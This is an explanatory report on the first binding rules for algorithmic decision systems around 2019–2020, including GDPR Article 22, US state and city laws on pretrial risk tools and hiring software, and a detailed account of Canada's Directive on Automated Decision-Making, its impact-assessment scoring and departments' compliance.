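# The first binding rules on algorithmic decision-making, 2019–2020: what they required and how they were enforced

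## Why governments began to write binding rules for algorithms

An automated decision system is software that makes, scores or recommends a decision about a person, using either fixed rules or machine learning. In 2019 and 2020 a few national, state and city governments adopted or proposed the first binding rules for such systems, meaning laws, ordinances, decrees or mandatory government directives rather than voluntary charters or lists of principles. Most of these rules covered a single use. Illinois regulated software that scores video job interviews, San Francisco barred its own agencies from using face recognition, and Idaho and California regulated the scores that judges see when deciding whether to jail someone before trial. But Canada's rules covered automated decisions across its federal departments.

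### Automated decisions in welfare, hiring and policing

Automated decision systems were common by 2019. *The year the wrong Amazon burnt*, Kayser-Bril's review of that year for the Berlin group AlgorithmWatch, described welfare as the field where automation was moving fastest. The Swedish city of Trelleborg, for example, used an algorithm to decide on welfare payments, using data including tax returns and employment records. Several companies sold hiring software that turned a candidate's video or text sample into a "psychometric" profile meant to predict job performance. Austria and Sweden allowed police to match a suspect's face automatically against databases of previous suspects and asylum seekers.

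A person judged by an algorithm usually sees only the result. Suppose a screening tool passes 60 of every 100 men who apply for a job and 40 of every 100 equally qualified women. A woman whom the tool rejects gets a single refusal. She may not know that software scored her, and she cannot see the other 199 results. The bias is visible only in the difference between the two pass rates, and only the employer and the software vendor have the data to calculate it. Even they can miss it. *Algorithmic Monocultures in Hiring* (2026) found significant disadvantage for some groups when it looked at individual positions, but the disadvantage was no longer visible when the researchers pooled the data.

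A system can also do harm without being biased against any group. If a benefits office's software cuts a claimant's payment because of a wrong employment record, she has to know which entry the software used before she can correct it, and an opaque system keeps her from finding out.

### What prompted rules by 2019

Published investigations had given specific examples of the problem. In 2016 the news organisation ProPublica examined COMPAS, a commercial tool that scores a defendant's risk of reoffending, using records of more than 7,000 people arrested in one Florida county. Among defendants who did not go on to reoffend, the tool had rated 44.9% of Black people and 23.5% of white people as higher risk. The vendor replied that a given score meant the same likelihood of reoffending for both groups. Researchers soon proved that when two groups have different rearrest rates, an imperfect score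 cannot both mean the same thing for each group and make errors at the same rates, so the dispute was partly about which kind of fairness a court should want. In 2018 the computer scientists Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru tested commercial software that guesses a person's gender from a photograph. It was wrong for up to 34.7% of darker-skinned women and at most 0.8% of lighter-skinned men. Reuters reported the same year that Amazon had abandoned an experimental recruiting tool that marked down CVs containing the word "women's".

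Companies and governments at first responded to such findings with statements of principle. The survey *Artificial Intelligence* (2019) mapped 84 sets of ethics guidelines, 20 of them from the United States and 19 from the European Union. According to a summary in the *State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 6, February 2022)* (2022), 88% of the documents were published after 2016, and transparency, fairness and privacy recurred often, but no principle appeared in all of them.

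By the end of 2019 the number of codes had passed 100, and doubts about them had grown. *AI governance map v.2.0*, a review of the year by the British innovation foundation Nesta, noted wide agreement on the principles but much less on how to apply them. It argued that such codes do little to change behaviour without regulation or some means of enforcement. Google had dissolved its ethics advisory board that April. By then, several of the largest technology companies were asking for binding regulation while lobbying harder over what it should contain.

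Many governments still preferred voluntary measures. *AI Regulation in the World* (Chagal-Feferkorn, 2021) recounts that in October 2020, 14 EU member states urged the European Commission to rely on self-regulation and voluntary labelling. France and the Netherlands were among them, although courts in both countries had by then ruled on government algorithms. The White House similarly warned federal agencies against holding AI to an impossibly high standard. Binding rules in the United States therefore came mostly from states and cities. *Regulation of Algorithmic Tools in the United States* (Yoo and Lai, 2020) contrasted their stricter laws for particular uses with the federal government's light-touch approach.

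That narrow approach can be defended on principle. *Strengthening legal protection against discrimination by algorithms and artificial intelligence* (2025) argues against a single law for all algorithmic decisions because a chess computer, a credit rating and a predictive policing system carry quite different risks. The drawback of regulating sector by sector is that older, general law must cover every use that has no law of its own.

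### The law that already applied

Discrimination law already covered decisions whether a person or a program made them. US employment regulators, for example, have long treated it as a warning sign when a group's selection rate is below four-fifths of the rate for the group selected most often. But the claimant usually has to find the disparity and bring the case. In August 2019 the US housing department proposed new defences for landlords, lenders and insurers whose algorithmic models produced discriminatory results, a plan that the digital rights group EFF called dangerous. Administrative law also requires a public authority to act within its powers, give reasons for certain decisions and allow an appeal, but people find it hard to use those rights when a score comes with no explanation.

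The EU had the most specific provision. Article 22 of its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which has applied since May 2018, prohibits decisions that software takes alone if they have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. It makes exceptions where the decision is necessary for a contract, EU or national law authorises it, or the person explicitly consents. The organisation must still provide safeguards, which under the contract and consent exceptions include the right to have a human step in and to contest the outcome. Data protection authorities can fine violators up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, and individuals can go to court.

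Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. Most systems in welfare, hiring and policing recommend a decision that an official or manager then signs, so an organisation can claim that Article 22 does not apply. The Court of Justice of the EU limited this argument in December 2023, in a case about the German credit-scoring company SCHUFA. It held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if a third party, such as a bank, draws strongly on it.

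Article 22 may yet change. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to EU digital law. AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, and EDRi (2026), a network of digital rights groups, both objected that it would abandon Article 22's general prohibition. Member states' governments were also wary, and an April 2026 working paper from the Council of the EU, *Omnibus VII (Digital Omnibus)* (2026), described a compromise that keeps the prohibition but lets an organisation treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even where a human could have made it. White reported in *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus* that the Council settled its negotiating position in October, but the European Parliament still had to agree its own, and the 2018 wording remained the law.

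### Idaho's and California's laws on pretrial risk tools

Pretrial risk assessment tools estimate whether a defendant will miss a court date or commit a new offence if released. According to EFF, they range from simple questionnaires to complex statistical models. *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making* (2025) reports that 119 US civil rights organisations signed a joint statement of concern about the tools in 2018.

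In 2019 Idaho passed a law on pretrial risk-assessment tools that EPIC's *Idaho Enacts Law Requiring Transparency in Pre-Trial Risk Assessments* (2019) described as the first of its kind in any state. Greg Chaney, a Republican representative, and Cherie Buckner-Webb, a Democratic senator, wanted to stop an algorithm from unfairly labelling defendants as likely future criminals, according to *Bipartisan bill seeks to prevent racial bias in criminal risk-assessment*, by the Boise television station KTVB. The bill passed the House by 66 votes to 2 and the Senate by 33 to none. The Idaho Legislature's *House Bill No. 118* (2019) requires the records used to build and validate a tool to be open to public inspection, auditing and testing. A party to a criminal case may review all the calculations and data behind the defendant's score. Builders and users may not claim trade secrecy to withhold the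 tool's records in a lawsuit.

The bill as Chaney introduced it would also have required proof that a tool was free of bias, but the final text dropped that requirement. It also sets no penalty and gives no agency the job of checking compliance. In practice, enforcement depends on a defence lawyer asking for the records after the tool has scored the client.

The California Legislature's *SB36* (2019) puts the burden on the agencies that use the tools. A pretrial services agency must validate its tool at least once every three years, preferably on recent local data. It must measure how accurately the tool predicts missed court dates and new offences, and any disparate effect by gender, race or ethnicity. The agency must also publish each question, its scoring and its weight, and it may not choose a tool whose terms would prevent this. The Judicial Council, which sets policy for the state's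 courts, must list the agencies that comply and publish yearly statistics, including each tool's accuracy for each group and how often judges depart from its recommendation.

The reports have been published. The Judicial Council of California (2024) reported that eight counties, including Los Angeles, used the Public Safety Assessment, seven used an Ohio tool, and four used versions of a Virginia tool. The validation deadline moved from 1 January 2021 in the 2019 text to 1 July 2021 on the council's *Pretrial Release* page. The council's recommendations on reducing bias, due in July 2022, came out in January 2023. SB 36 creates a public record that others can use in their arguments, but it sets no penalty for an agency that fails to validate its tool, and for some agencies the duty to supply data applies only if the state provides enough money.

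### The federal bill and the dates of the wave

On 10 April 2019, senators and representatives introduced a much broader bill, the Algorithmic Accountability Act. It would have required companies to assess their high-risk automated decision systems for accuracy, bias, privacy and security, and to fix the flaws they found. Neither chamber voted on it. Bills that had not reached a floor vote lapsed when a new Congress began in January 2021 (Gibson Dunn, *Fourth Quarter and 2020 Annual Review of Artificial Intelligence and Automated Systems*, 2021), and later versions of the Act have not passed either.

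The table lists the dates of the main rules in the order they were proposed. It includes the French and Dutch laws, which are older than the rest, because courts tested them in 2019 and 2020.

| Rule | Proposed | Adopted | In force | First enforced |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Netherlands: law authorising SyRI, a system for detecting welfare fraud | 2013 | October 2013 | January 2014 | February 2020, when a court struck the law down |
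| France: duty to disclose the use of algorithms in administrative decisions | December 2015 | October 2016 | September 2017 | Court cases from 2019 |
| New York City: task force on the city's own systems | August 2017 | December 2017 | January 2018 | No power to compel disclosure |
| Canada: Directive on Automated Decision-Making | 2018 (drafts) | Early 2019 | April 2019; compliance due from April 2020 | Left to oversight within government |
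| California: SB 36, pretrial tools | December 2018 | October 2019 | January 2020 | No penalty; yearly public reports |
| San Francisco: ban on face recognition by city agencies | January 2019 | May 2019 | Mid-2019 | Left largely to lawsuits |
| Idaho: House Bill 118, pretrial tools | February 2019 | March 2019 | July 2019 | No penalty or enforcing agency |
| Illinois: AI-scored video interviews | February 2019 | August 2019 | January 2020 | No penalty or enforcing agency in the original act |
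| United States: Algorithmic Accountability Act | April 2019 | Did not pass | – | – |
| New York City: bias audits of hiring tools | February 2020 | Late 2021 | January 2023 | July 2023, when city enforcement began |

In 2020 other governments chose voluntary measures. New Zealand's agencies signed an Algorithm Charter, and Amsterdam and Helsinki opened public registers of the automated systems they used.

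### Adoption or enforcement

New York City's hiring law shows how long it can take for a proposed rule to be enforced. Council members proposed it in February 2020 and adopted it in 2021. *Fairness Drift* (2026) records that it came into force on 1 January 2023 and that enforcement began on 5 July 2023. For a rejected applicant, the enforcement date is the one that matters, and it came more than three years after the proposal. Adoption does not guarantee that a law will take effect. Colorado passed a broad act on high-risk AI in 2024, postponed it, and in May 2026 replaced it with a statute that drops the duties to assess impacts and manage risks.

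Two common means of enforcement work poorly when people cannot see the harm. Under complaint-driven enforcement, a regulator acts mainly when someone reports a breach. A private right of action lets an affected person sue directly. Both depend on someone already suspecting that a system treated them unlawfully.

US fair-lending law offers an alternative in which regulators supervise lenders without waiting for a borrower to complain. *The Fair Lending Model* (2026) attributes much of the law's success to this supervision and finds it almost entirely missing from recent proposals on algorithmic discrimination. The study also warns that even strong enforcement can have disappointing results, because regulators struggle to predict how firms will respond.

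A rule may matter before anyone enforces it. Firms can change their practices as soon as a legislature votes, and journalists and lawyers can make use of a disclosure requirement. For each of these rules, then, it is an open question whether regulation began when a government adopted the rule or only when someone made an agency or company comply. Published assessments, audits, complaints, penalties and court rulings can settle that question.

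## Canada's directive: how the impact score works

Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making requires a federal department to complete an algorithmic impact assessment (AIA) before it uses software to make or support a decision about a person. The AIA is a questionnaire about the system's risks and safeguards. The answers produce a score that places the system at one of four impact levels. The level determines many of the department's duties, including whether a human must make the final decision.

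### An instrument inside government

The Treasury Board, a committee of cabinet ministers that oversees government spending and administration, issued the directive. Its department, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, began drafting it in October 2017. The Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* lists later steps, including a workshop in January 2018 with over 100 participants from federal bodies and a consultation with the federal privacy commissioner that September. The directive took effect on 1 April 2019, and departments had until 1 April 2020 to comply.

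The directive is an instruction from the Treasury Board to departments, not a statute, and Parliament never voted on it. Mabkhout, whose article in the law journal Lex Electronica uses the directive as its example, writes that such instruments steer how officials use their discretion but lack true binding legal status. The directive is still mandatory for officials, and it makes one person, usually the assistant deputy minister in charge of the programme, responsible for meeting each requirement.

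If a department uses an automated system to help refuse someone a benefit, the directive gives her no right to sue over a missing impact assessment. She can still challenge the refusal through whatever appeal already applied to it, and the department must provide her with those options.

An internal instrument is also easier to change than a statute. The government amended the directive in April 2021, April 2023 and June 2025, each time after a review.

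### Which bodies and systems the directive covers

The Government of Canada's *Guide on the Scope of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, last updated in June 2025, sets five conditions that must all be met for the directive to apply. A department must be using the system. The system must date from after 1 April 2020, play a part in an administrative decision, assist or replace human judgement, and be in production, meaning in use with effects on real people.

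About 97 federal institutions count as departments. The Canada Revenue Agency, which assesses taxes and pays several benefits, does not have to comply with the directive because its founding statute exempts it. Invest in Canada, which promotes investment, is exempt for the same reason. The Department of National Defence meets the legal definition of a department, but the armed forces do not.

The 2023 text of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* also excludes seven agents of Parliament, the watchdogs that report to Parliament and not to a minister. They are the auditor general, the chief electoral officer, and the commissioners for lobbying, official languages, information, privacy and public sector integrity. The Government of Canada's *Text changes to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024), a November draft that preceded the latest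 amendments, proposed deleting this list and encouraging bodies outside the directive to follow it as good practice. Deleting the list would not by itself bring the seven under the directive, because it applies only to institutions subject to its parent policy, the Policy on Service and Digital.

An administrative decision is one that an official makes under legal powers and that affects someone's rights, privileges or interests, such as a decision on a permit or on entry to Canada. Unlike Article 22 of the GDPR, the directive also applies when a system gives an officer a score, a recommendation or a summary of a file and the officer decides, so an organisation cannot avoid the rule by having a person sign off on the result.

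Whether the directive covers a system depends on whether it replaces judgement, more than on how advanced its technology is, so even a simple set of rules can be covered. According to the scope guide, the directive covers software that sorts applications by complexity using machine-derived criteria, but not software that sorts them by age or province under a legislative rule that needs no interpretation. It covers a tool that screens CVs for a government job, but not a chatbot that directs people to the right web page. Departments decide whether a system is covered, with advice from their lawyers and a team at the Secretariat.

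The date condition leaves out older software. A system that a department bought in 2018 and has only maintained since needs no assessment, however serious its effects. It comes under the directive once the department changes it in a way that could affect decisions, for example by upgrading its analytical capabilities or applying it to a new group of people. Security patches and a move to cloud hosting do not count. Retraining a model counts only if it significantly changes what the system can do.

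Systems in test environments are exempt, so that the duties do not burden research. The exemption ends when results affect real people, so even a small pilot counts as in production if its outputs contribute to actual decisions.

The parent policy also exempts national security systems. According to the guide, departments should still follow as much of the directive as they can for those systems without harming security, and can sometimes publish an assessment. A department that cannot meet a requirement for some other reason may ask the Enterprise Architecture Review Board, a government-wide technology board, for an exception.

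### How the amendments changed the directive

The Government of Canada's *Amendments to the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2023) made the largest change to the directive's scope by extending it to internal services. The directive now protects federal employees and job applicants when software helps with hiring, performance management or security screening. The amendments also required departments to publish the assessment and the findings of any peer review before launching a system. The review behind the amendments, Bitar, Hall and Deshaies's *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision-Making 3rd Review*, had listed the timing of publication among the directive's problems.

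The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2021) required departments to test a system's data for unintended bias. The 2023 version also required them to test the underlying model, which can produce unfair results even from sound data. New systems had six months to comply, and existing ones had a year, until 25 April 2024.

The government amended the directive again on 24 June 2025, saying it aimed to increase transparency about systems and their impacts, strengthen senior officials' accountability, and improve testing and monitoring. *Progress on AI in government* records that the questionnaire was also updated then with more detailed questions about systems, algorithms and impacts. *SCITUS* (2026), a proposal for adapting a US risk management framework to Canadian rules, gives 24 June 2026 as the compliance deadline for existing systems. It is a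 secondary source, but that date would give those systems one year to comply, as the 2023 amendments did.

The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat sought comments on the proposed changes in the autumn of 2024 as part of its *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024). The November draft describes the changes in detail and is a good guide to the direction of the 2025 amendments, but not to their final text. For instance, the duty to consult lawyers is 6.3.10 in the draft and 6.3.12 in the Secretariat's current guidance.

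### From answers to a score

The May 2026 version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* describes a two-part questionnaire. The first part has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and produces the raw impact score. The second has 41 questions about safeguards, worth up to 77 points, and produces the mitigation score. The table compares these figures with those in an earlier version of the tool page.

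| Area | Questions now | Maximum points now | Maximum points in the earlier version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | 27 |
| System | 9 | 17 | 0 |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | 6 |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | 7 |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | 42 |
| Data | 16 | 55 | 44 |
| Raw impact score | 65 | 169 | 126 |
| Consultations | 4 | 10 | 2 |
| De-risking and mitigation | 37 | 67 | 44 |
| Mitigation score | 41 | 77 | 46 |

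The project questions cover topics such as why a department is automating and whether the people affected belong to disadvantaged groups. The impact questions cover effects on rights, health, privacy and economic interests, how long those effects last, and whether they are reversible. The data questions cover personal information, security classification and measures against bias. In the earlier version, a department listed what its system could do, such as recognising images or assessing risk, but the answer added nothing to the score. The system and algorithm areas together now account for 32 of the 169 points, up from 6 of 126.

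Each answer carries a fixed number of points. In an example from *aia-eia-js*, the Government of Canada's public repository for the tool's code, "Yes" adds three points and "No" adds none. The use of personal data raises the score. Kaye (2024), of the World Privacy Forum, a research group, learned from two members of the team that officials at the Secretariat chose the weights by judging how important each question was relative to the others. Kaye's *How Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved* also warns that scores of this kind can create risks of their own if people misread them or rely on them without enough guidance.

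The department's own staff fill in the questionnaire, and the Secretariat advises them to involve lawyers, privacy officers and specialists in the service concerned as well as technical staff. They complete it at the start of the design phase, to learn which duties the department will face, and again just before launch, to confirm that the results match the system the department built. The department publishes the second assessment in English and French on the government's open data portal, and the newer federal AI register draws on these assessments.

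Once both totals are known, the calculation has two steps. If the mitigation score is below 80% of its maximum, the current score equals the raw impact score. If it is 80% or more, the tool deducts 15% from the raw score:

- current score = raw score, if mitigation points ÷ 77 is less than 0.80
- current score = 0.85 × raw score, if mitigation points ÷ 77 is 0.80 or more

The current score, as a percentage, then decides the level.

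| Level | Meaning | Percentage |
|---|---|---|
| I | Little to no impact | 0–25% |
| II | Moderate impact | 26–50% |
| III | High impact | 51–75% |
| IV | Very high impact | 76–100% |

The Secretariat does not say what the percentage is a percentage of. The natural reading is the maximum raw score, now 169, because the current score is the raw score with or without the deduction. One published case is consistent with this. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* for a machine-learning model that helps manage the Employment Insurance workload shows a raw score of 30 and a mitigation score of 29. On the earlier scale, 29 of 46 mitigation points is 63%, too low for the deduction, so the current score stayed at 30. That is 24% of 126, the maximum raw score at the time, and the system was at Level I. The bands use whole numbers, and the Secretariat's tool page has no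 rule for a result such as 50.3%.

The maximum score has changed, so raw scores from different years are not comparable. A raw score of 90 was 71% of the earlier maximum but is 53% of the current one.

Because the score adds up points from several areas, severe effects on people cannot by themselves raise a system to Level III. A system that scored the maximum for both impact and type of decision, 60 points together, and nothing in any other area would reach 36% and land at Level II, though real systems nearly always pick up points elsewhere. The 2023 directive described the levels almost entirely by severity, with irreversible and perpetual effects at Level IV. The November 2024 draft rewrote the descriptions to include the operating context, the type of technology and the sensitivity of the data, which is closer to what the score counts.

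When staff do not know the answer to a question, the Secretariat tells them to choose the option with the lowest score. This is cautious for questions about safeguards, since the department gets no credit for a measure it cannot confirm, but it can understate risk, because an unknown danger gets the lowest available score.

### What each level requires

The level determines how much the department must do before and after launch. The table lists the main duties in the 2023 text. "Clients" are the people and businesses that a decision concerns.

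| Duty | Level I | Level II | Level III | Level IV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notice | None | Plain-language notice in every service channel | The same notice, plus published documentation about the system | As Level III |
| Explanation | Published explanation of common results | Individual explanation with any refusal or regulatory action | As Level II | As Level II |
| Peer review | None | At least one expert | At least one expert | At least two experts |
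| Analysis of effects on different groups | None | Required | Required | Required |
| Training | None | Documentation on the system | Documentation and courses | Documentation and recurring courses, with proof of completion |
| Final decision | The system may decide | The system may decide | A human must decide | A human must decide |
| Approval to operate | None | None | Deputy head | Treasury Board |

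Notice comes before the decision and tells clients that a system will make it or help make it. The explanation that follows the decision can be general at Level I, such as a web page on how the system reaches its most common results. From Level II upward, anyone who loses a benefit or service must receive a plain-language explanation of their own case.

In peer review, someone who did not build the system examines it. The reviewer can be an academic, a researcher from a non-governmental organisation, a contractor with the right expertise, or an expert from another part of government. The department chooses the reviewer and must publish the review or a plain-language summary before launch. The 2023 text allowed a department to publish the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal instead. At Level IV, government experts can come only from bodies such as Statistics Canada and the National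 Research Council. The Government of Canada's *Guide to Peer Review of Automated Decision Systems*, from January 2025, adds that reviewers must hold a suitable security clearance or be able to obtain one.

The analysis of effects on different groups, called Gender-based Analysis Plus, covers factors such as gender, age, disability, race and income. The department must also set out how it will deal with any risks it finds.

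Level III systems need approval from the deputy head, the senior civil servant in charge of the department that wants to use them. Only Level IV systems need approval from a body outside the department.

*SCITUS* lists an independent audit among the duties at Level IV, but the official table does not. The closest duty in the table is the review by two experts.

Other duties apply at every level. A department must consult its lawyers from the concept stage, test for bias before launch, monitor results afterwards and publish information on how well the system meets its goals. If a department buys proprietary software, the government must keep the right to access and test it, and to let outsiders audit it, for an investigation or court case. Canada leaves this access to the licence terms, whereas Idaho's pretrial law sets it directly. The 2023 text also required departments to release source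 code the government owns, except for highly classified data and material exempt under access-to-information law.

The November 2024 draft would have strengthened the requirements at the lower levels most. It proposed notice and some training at every level, and approval by an assistant deputy minister for systems at Levels I and II, which had needed no such approval. At Levels III and IV, the people reviewing a system's output would have to check it for accuracy and be able to override it. Departments would also have to record complaints and cases where staff overrode the system, and use those records to correct faults. But the draft left out the duty to release source code.

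### What one point can change

Suppose a department builds a system to recommend which applicants should receive a disability benefit, and the department's answers to the risk questions give a raw impact score of 90. That is 53% of 169, so the raw score alone would put the system at Level III.

The mitigation score now decides whether it stays there. Eighty per cent of 77 is 61.6, and no one can score a fraction of a point, so the department needs 62. The two possible outcomes are:

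| | 61 mitigation points | 62 mitigation points |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the 77 available | 79.2% | 80.5% |
| Deduction | None | 15% of 90 = 13.5 |
| Current score | 90 | 76.5 |
| Share of 169 | 53% | 45% |
| Level | III | II |

Under the 2023 duties, the department with 61 points must have a human make the final decision on each application. With 62 points, it may let the system decide. It also no longer has to get its deputy head's approval, put its staff through training courses or publish the additional documentation about the system. In both cases, the department must have one peer reviewer, analyze the system's effects on different groups, and give an individual explanation to anyone refused. The applicants and the risks the department reported are also the same.

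That single point might come from an answer about consultations or record-keeping. The deduction is all or nothing, so a department with 62 points gets the same reduction as one with 77, and a department with 61 gets none. For most systems, the deduction doesn't change the level. With the present maximum, it moves a system down a level only if the raw score is roughly between 44 and 49, 86 and 99, or 129 and 149. It never moves a system down two levels, and a system with a raw score of 153 or more stays at Level IV whatever its safeguards.

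The reduction reasonably encourages departments to add safeguards early, and a department that gets from 61 to 62 by adding a real safeguard has done what the rule intends. But the safeguards that earn the reduction differ from the duties it removes. Good audit trails and careful handling of personal data do not replace a human decision on whether someone receives a benefit.

The department supplies all of these answers itself. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment*, an older version of the online form, states that the answers stay on the user's own computer, where the government cannot see them, and that staff may use the tool as often as they need. A department can therefore test how different answers affect the level without the Secretariat seeing its drafts. According to the tool page, carrying out the measures a level requires does not lower the level, but completing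 a new assessment with updated project information can.

Privacy officials should review the assessment before publication, and staff must be ready to supply documents supporting their answers on request. Publication lets outsiders compare the answers with what they know of the system. From Level II upward, an expert also reviews the system, and the November 2024 draft would have had that expert review the assessment too. These checks don't require anyone outside the department to confirm the score before the system goes live, except at Level IV, where the Treasury Board must approve the system.

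### Who checks, and what happens to a department that does not comply

The Secretariat's Office of the Chief Information Officer maintains the questionnaire, helps departments complete and publish the assessment, and oversees whether they comply. Departments are largely free to decide whether to involve the office before a launch, but Benoit Deshaies, a director at the Secretariat who co-wrote the third review, told Kaye that assessments tend to be more robust when they do. In the early years IT departments often ran the assessments alone, and Deshaies doubted that technical staff without a background in law or social impacts were well equipped for the task.

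The 2023 text makes the chief information officer responsible for issuing guidance, maintaining the tool and working with other governments. It does not mention inspecting systems or auditing scores. The November 2024 draft would have had the officer monitor how departments carry out the directive, recommend improvements and publish a yearly summary of departments' reports. It also proposed that each department send the Secretariat, before launch, a summary of how its system is fair, effective and transparent and meets the directive's requirements. The current tool page refers to two reporting duties where the 2023 text had one, which suggests that some version of the pre-launch summary was adopted. If so, the Secretariat now learns of a new system before it starts, but still depends on the department's own account.

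Under the 2023 text, the Treasury Board may respond to non-compliance with any measure that it considers appropriate and that the Financial Administration Act allows. That act is the main statute on how the federal government manages its money and staff. For the consequences, the text refers to a separate government-wide framework, which has one list for institutions and another for individual officials. The text sets no fine and does not require a department to stop running a system if it has failed to publish an assessment. The Treasury Board consists of ministers, so any sanction would come from within the government that runs the system.

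The November 2024 draft proposed deleting the section on consequences. The directive would then no longer have mentioned sanctions, though the Treasury Board would have kept its powers, which come from the Act.

According to *SCITUS*, Bill C-36, which the federal government tabled on 15 June 2026, would require private companies to disclose and explain automated decisions with legal or similarly significant effects. The federal privacy commissioner could impose penalties of up to C$10 million or 3% of global revenue. The directive gives the commissioner no comparable power over federal departments.

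## How far Canadian departments have complied

Canadian federal departments have published about 25 algorithmic impact assessments since the directive took effect in April 2019. The federal government's first register of its AI systems, released in November 2025, has 409 entries. The difference between these figures does not measure non-compliance, because the register includes many systems that need no assessment, and neither the register nor the government's data portal shows how many do need one.

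### From one assessment to about 25

The first published assessment came from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat itself and was for a time the only one. It covered the ATIP Online Request Service, a website where people request government records. The assessment's Government of Canada record still refers to the "proposed" directive and describes a questionnaire of around 57 questions, about half the present number.

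In their 2022 report, the third review of the directive, Bitar and colleagues counted five assessments. They offered three possible reasons for the low number: the directive covered only systems that departments had built or bought after April 2020, the pandemic had drawn staff away to other work, and many institutions may not have known about the directive or understood which systems it covered. The review cites a briefing by Shared Services Canada, the government's IT provider, which found that about 80% of federal institutions were exploring AI in 2019–20 and documented more than 300 projects. Five is a very small number even though many of those projects would have been too old or too experimental to need an assessment.

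Departments then began publishing assessments faster. The World Privacy Forum (2024) reported 22 published assessments in August 2024. Since then, departments have added at least three more to the Open Government Portal, where they must publish them. These cover a border agency programme for reporting by smartphone (November 2024), a police transcription tool (portal entry dated December 2024) and facial recognition for passports (dated August 2025 on the portal). That makes at least 25, unless a department has withdrawn one.

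The table shows 16 of these assessments by department.

| Department or agency | Assessments | What the systems are for |
|---|---|---|
| Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada | 6 | Sorting overseas visa applications; visitor records; privately sponsored refugees; two projects on work permits; facial recognition for passports |
| Veterans Affairs Canada | 2 | Mental health benefit; disability benefit |
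| Royal Canadian Mounted Police | 2 | Classifying images of child sexual exploitation; transcribing and translating speech |
| Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat | 2 | Requests for government records; a staffing pilot |
| Public Health Agency of Canada | 1 | Recognising proof of vaccination in the ArriveCAN travel app |
| Canada Border Services Agency | 1 | Reporting by smartphone, with facial recognition |
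| Public Services and Procurement Canada | 1 | An AI assistant for a backlog of pay cases |
| Employment and Social Development Canada | 1 | Managing the Employment Insurance workload |

The immigration department has published far more assessments than any other department. The World Privacy Forum's *AI Governance on the Ground* put its share at nearly half of the total. Dawn Hall, a Secretariat official who co-wrote the third review, told the Forum that the department's assessments had improved since it began involving staff from more disciplines.

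Counting the assessments by impact level is harder, because listings on the Open Government Portal give each one's publisher, release date and a short description, but not its level. A reader has to open the department's results file to learn, for example, that the Employment Insurance model was at Level I. Outsiders therefore cannot easily tell how many systems have reached Level III, where a human must make the final decision.

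### What a visa applicant can learn from an assessment

In January 2022 the immigration department published an assessment that the Open Government Portal lists as "Advanced Analytics Triage of Overseas Temporary Resident Visa Applications". Triage here means sorting applications into groups. If the department refuses a visa, the applicant's lawyer can look up the assessment.

The lawyer first learns that software sorts applications like hers, which a refusal letter might not mention. The published results also include the department's answers about the system and its data. According to Bitar and colleagues, the form asks whether the system can produce an audit trail of all its past recommendations or decisions. If the department answered yes, a record probably exists and the lawyer can ask for it.

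The assessment describes a system, but the lawyer's question is about one application. The questionnaire does not cover whether the software sorted this woman's file, which group it put her in, which facts about her affected the sorting, or whether the officer who refused her had seen the result. In 2022 it also did not require the department to justify its use of automation. Staff only had to identify business reasons, such as lower costs or better decisions.

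A refused applicant who wanted to learn about her case would need either an explanation of the refusal, which the directive requires for systems rated Level II or higher, or her file. The file might not show what part software played in the decision. The directive required departments to document the decisions of automated systems, but Bitar and colleagues found it unclear whether this covered a system's output when a human then made the decision, as can happen when software only sorts the files. In 2024 the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat proposed rewording the requirement to cover a system's assessments as well as its decisions.

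### The federal register and what it leaves out

The register was meant to show all of the government's use of AI, including systems outside the directive. The Government of Canada calls the November 2025 release a "minimum viable product", an early version for gathering feedback. Officials compiled it from existing impact assessments, access-to-information requests, answers to questions in Parliament, descriptions of the government's stores of personal information, and an inventory of services. A system that none of those sources mentioned could be missing. Only 42 institutions appear in the register. The government has more than 200 departments and agencies, and the directive covers about 97 of them.

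In *Bureaucratic Silences*, a paper for FAccT, an academic conference on fairness, accountability and transparency in computing, Das, Tessono and colleagues (2026) examined all 409 entries in the register. They counted how often each type of user, developer, status and data source appeared. They also read the descriptions against a framework for studying algorithms in government that covers the algorithm itself, the administrative process around it, and the discretion of the people who use it. One researcher coded the entries, and all four authors then discussed and revised the codes. They did not test any system or interview the staff who used it, so the study covers what the register discloses, not how well the systems work.

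They found that 86.3% of the systems were for government employees. Typical examples were chatbots for internal services, legal research software, and tools for summarising and translating documents. Microsoft alone supplied 46 systems. The descriptions emphasised efficiency and technical features and gave much less information in three areas:

- **Discretion.** The border agency's Fuzzy Search flags high-risk travellers and goods for officers. It draws on 28 banks of personal data, more than any other system in the register. But the entry gives almost no information about what officers do with a flag, so a reader can't tell whether it is a suggestion or whether it automatically leads to further checks.
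- **Training.** Entries for systems used in medical assessment or security screening rarely explain how staff learn to interpret the output or notice mistakes.
- **Uncertainty.** Some entries describe their system openly as a pilot. Others stress its accuracy or reliability without mentioning errors, and a further group mentions no risks or limits at all. The entry for a tool that checks identity documents says that it works "when certain criteria are met" and leaves out problems such as poor image quality and new kinds of fraud.

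The register omits details that matter to anyone who wants to challenge a decision. A traveller whom officers keep stopping at the border can learn from the register that Fuzzy Search exists, but not whether an officer is free to ignore it.

Das and colleagues also found no register entry named Chinook, the widely criticized software that the immigration department uses to process applications for visitor visas, study permits and work permits. They could not tell whether the department had left it out or listed it under another name.

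### Why 409 entries and 25 assessments do not prove a breach

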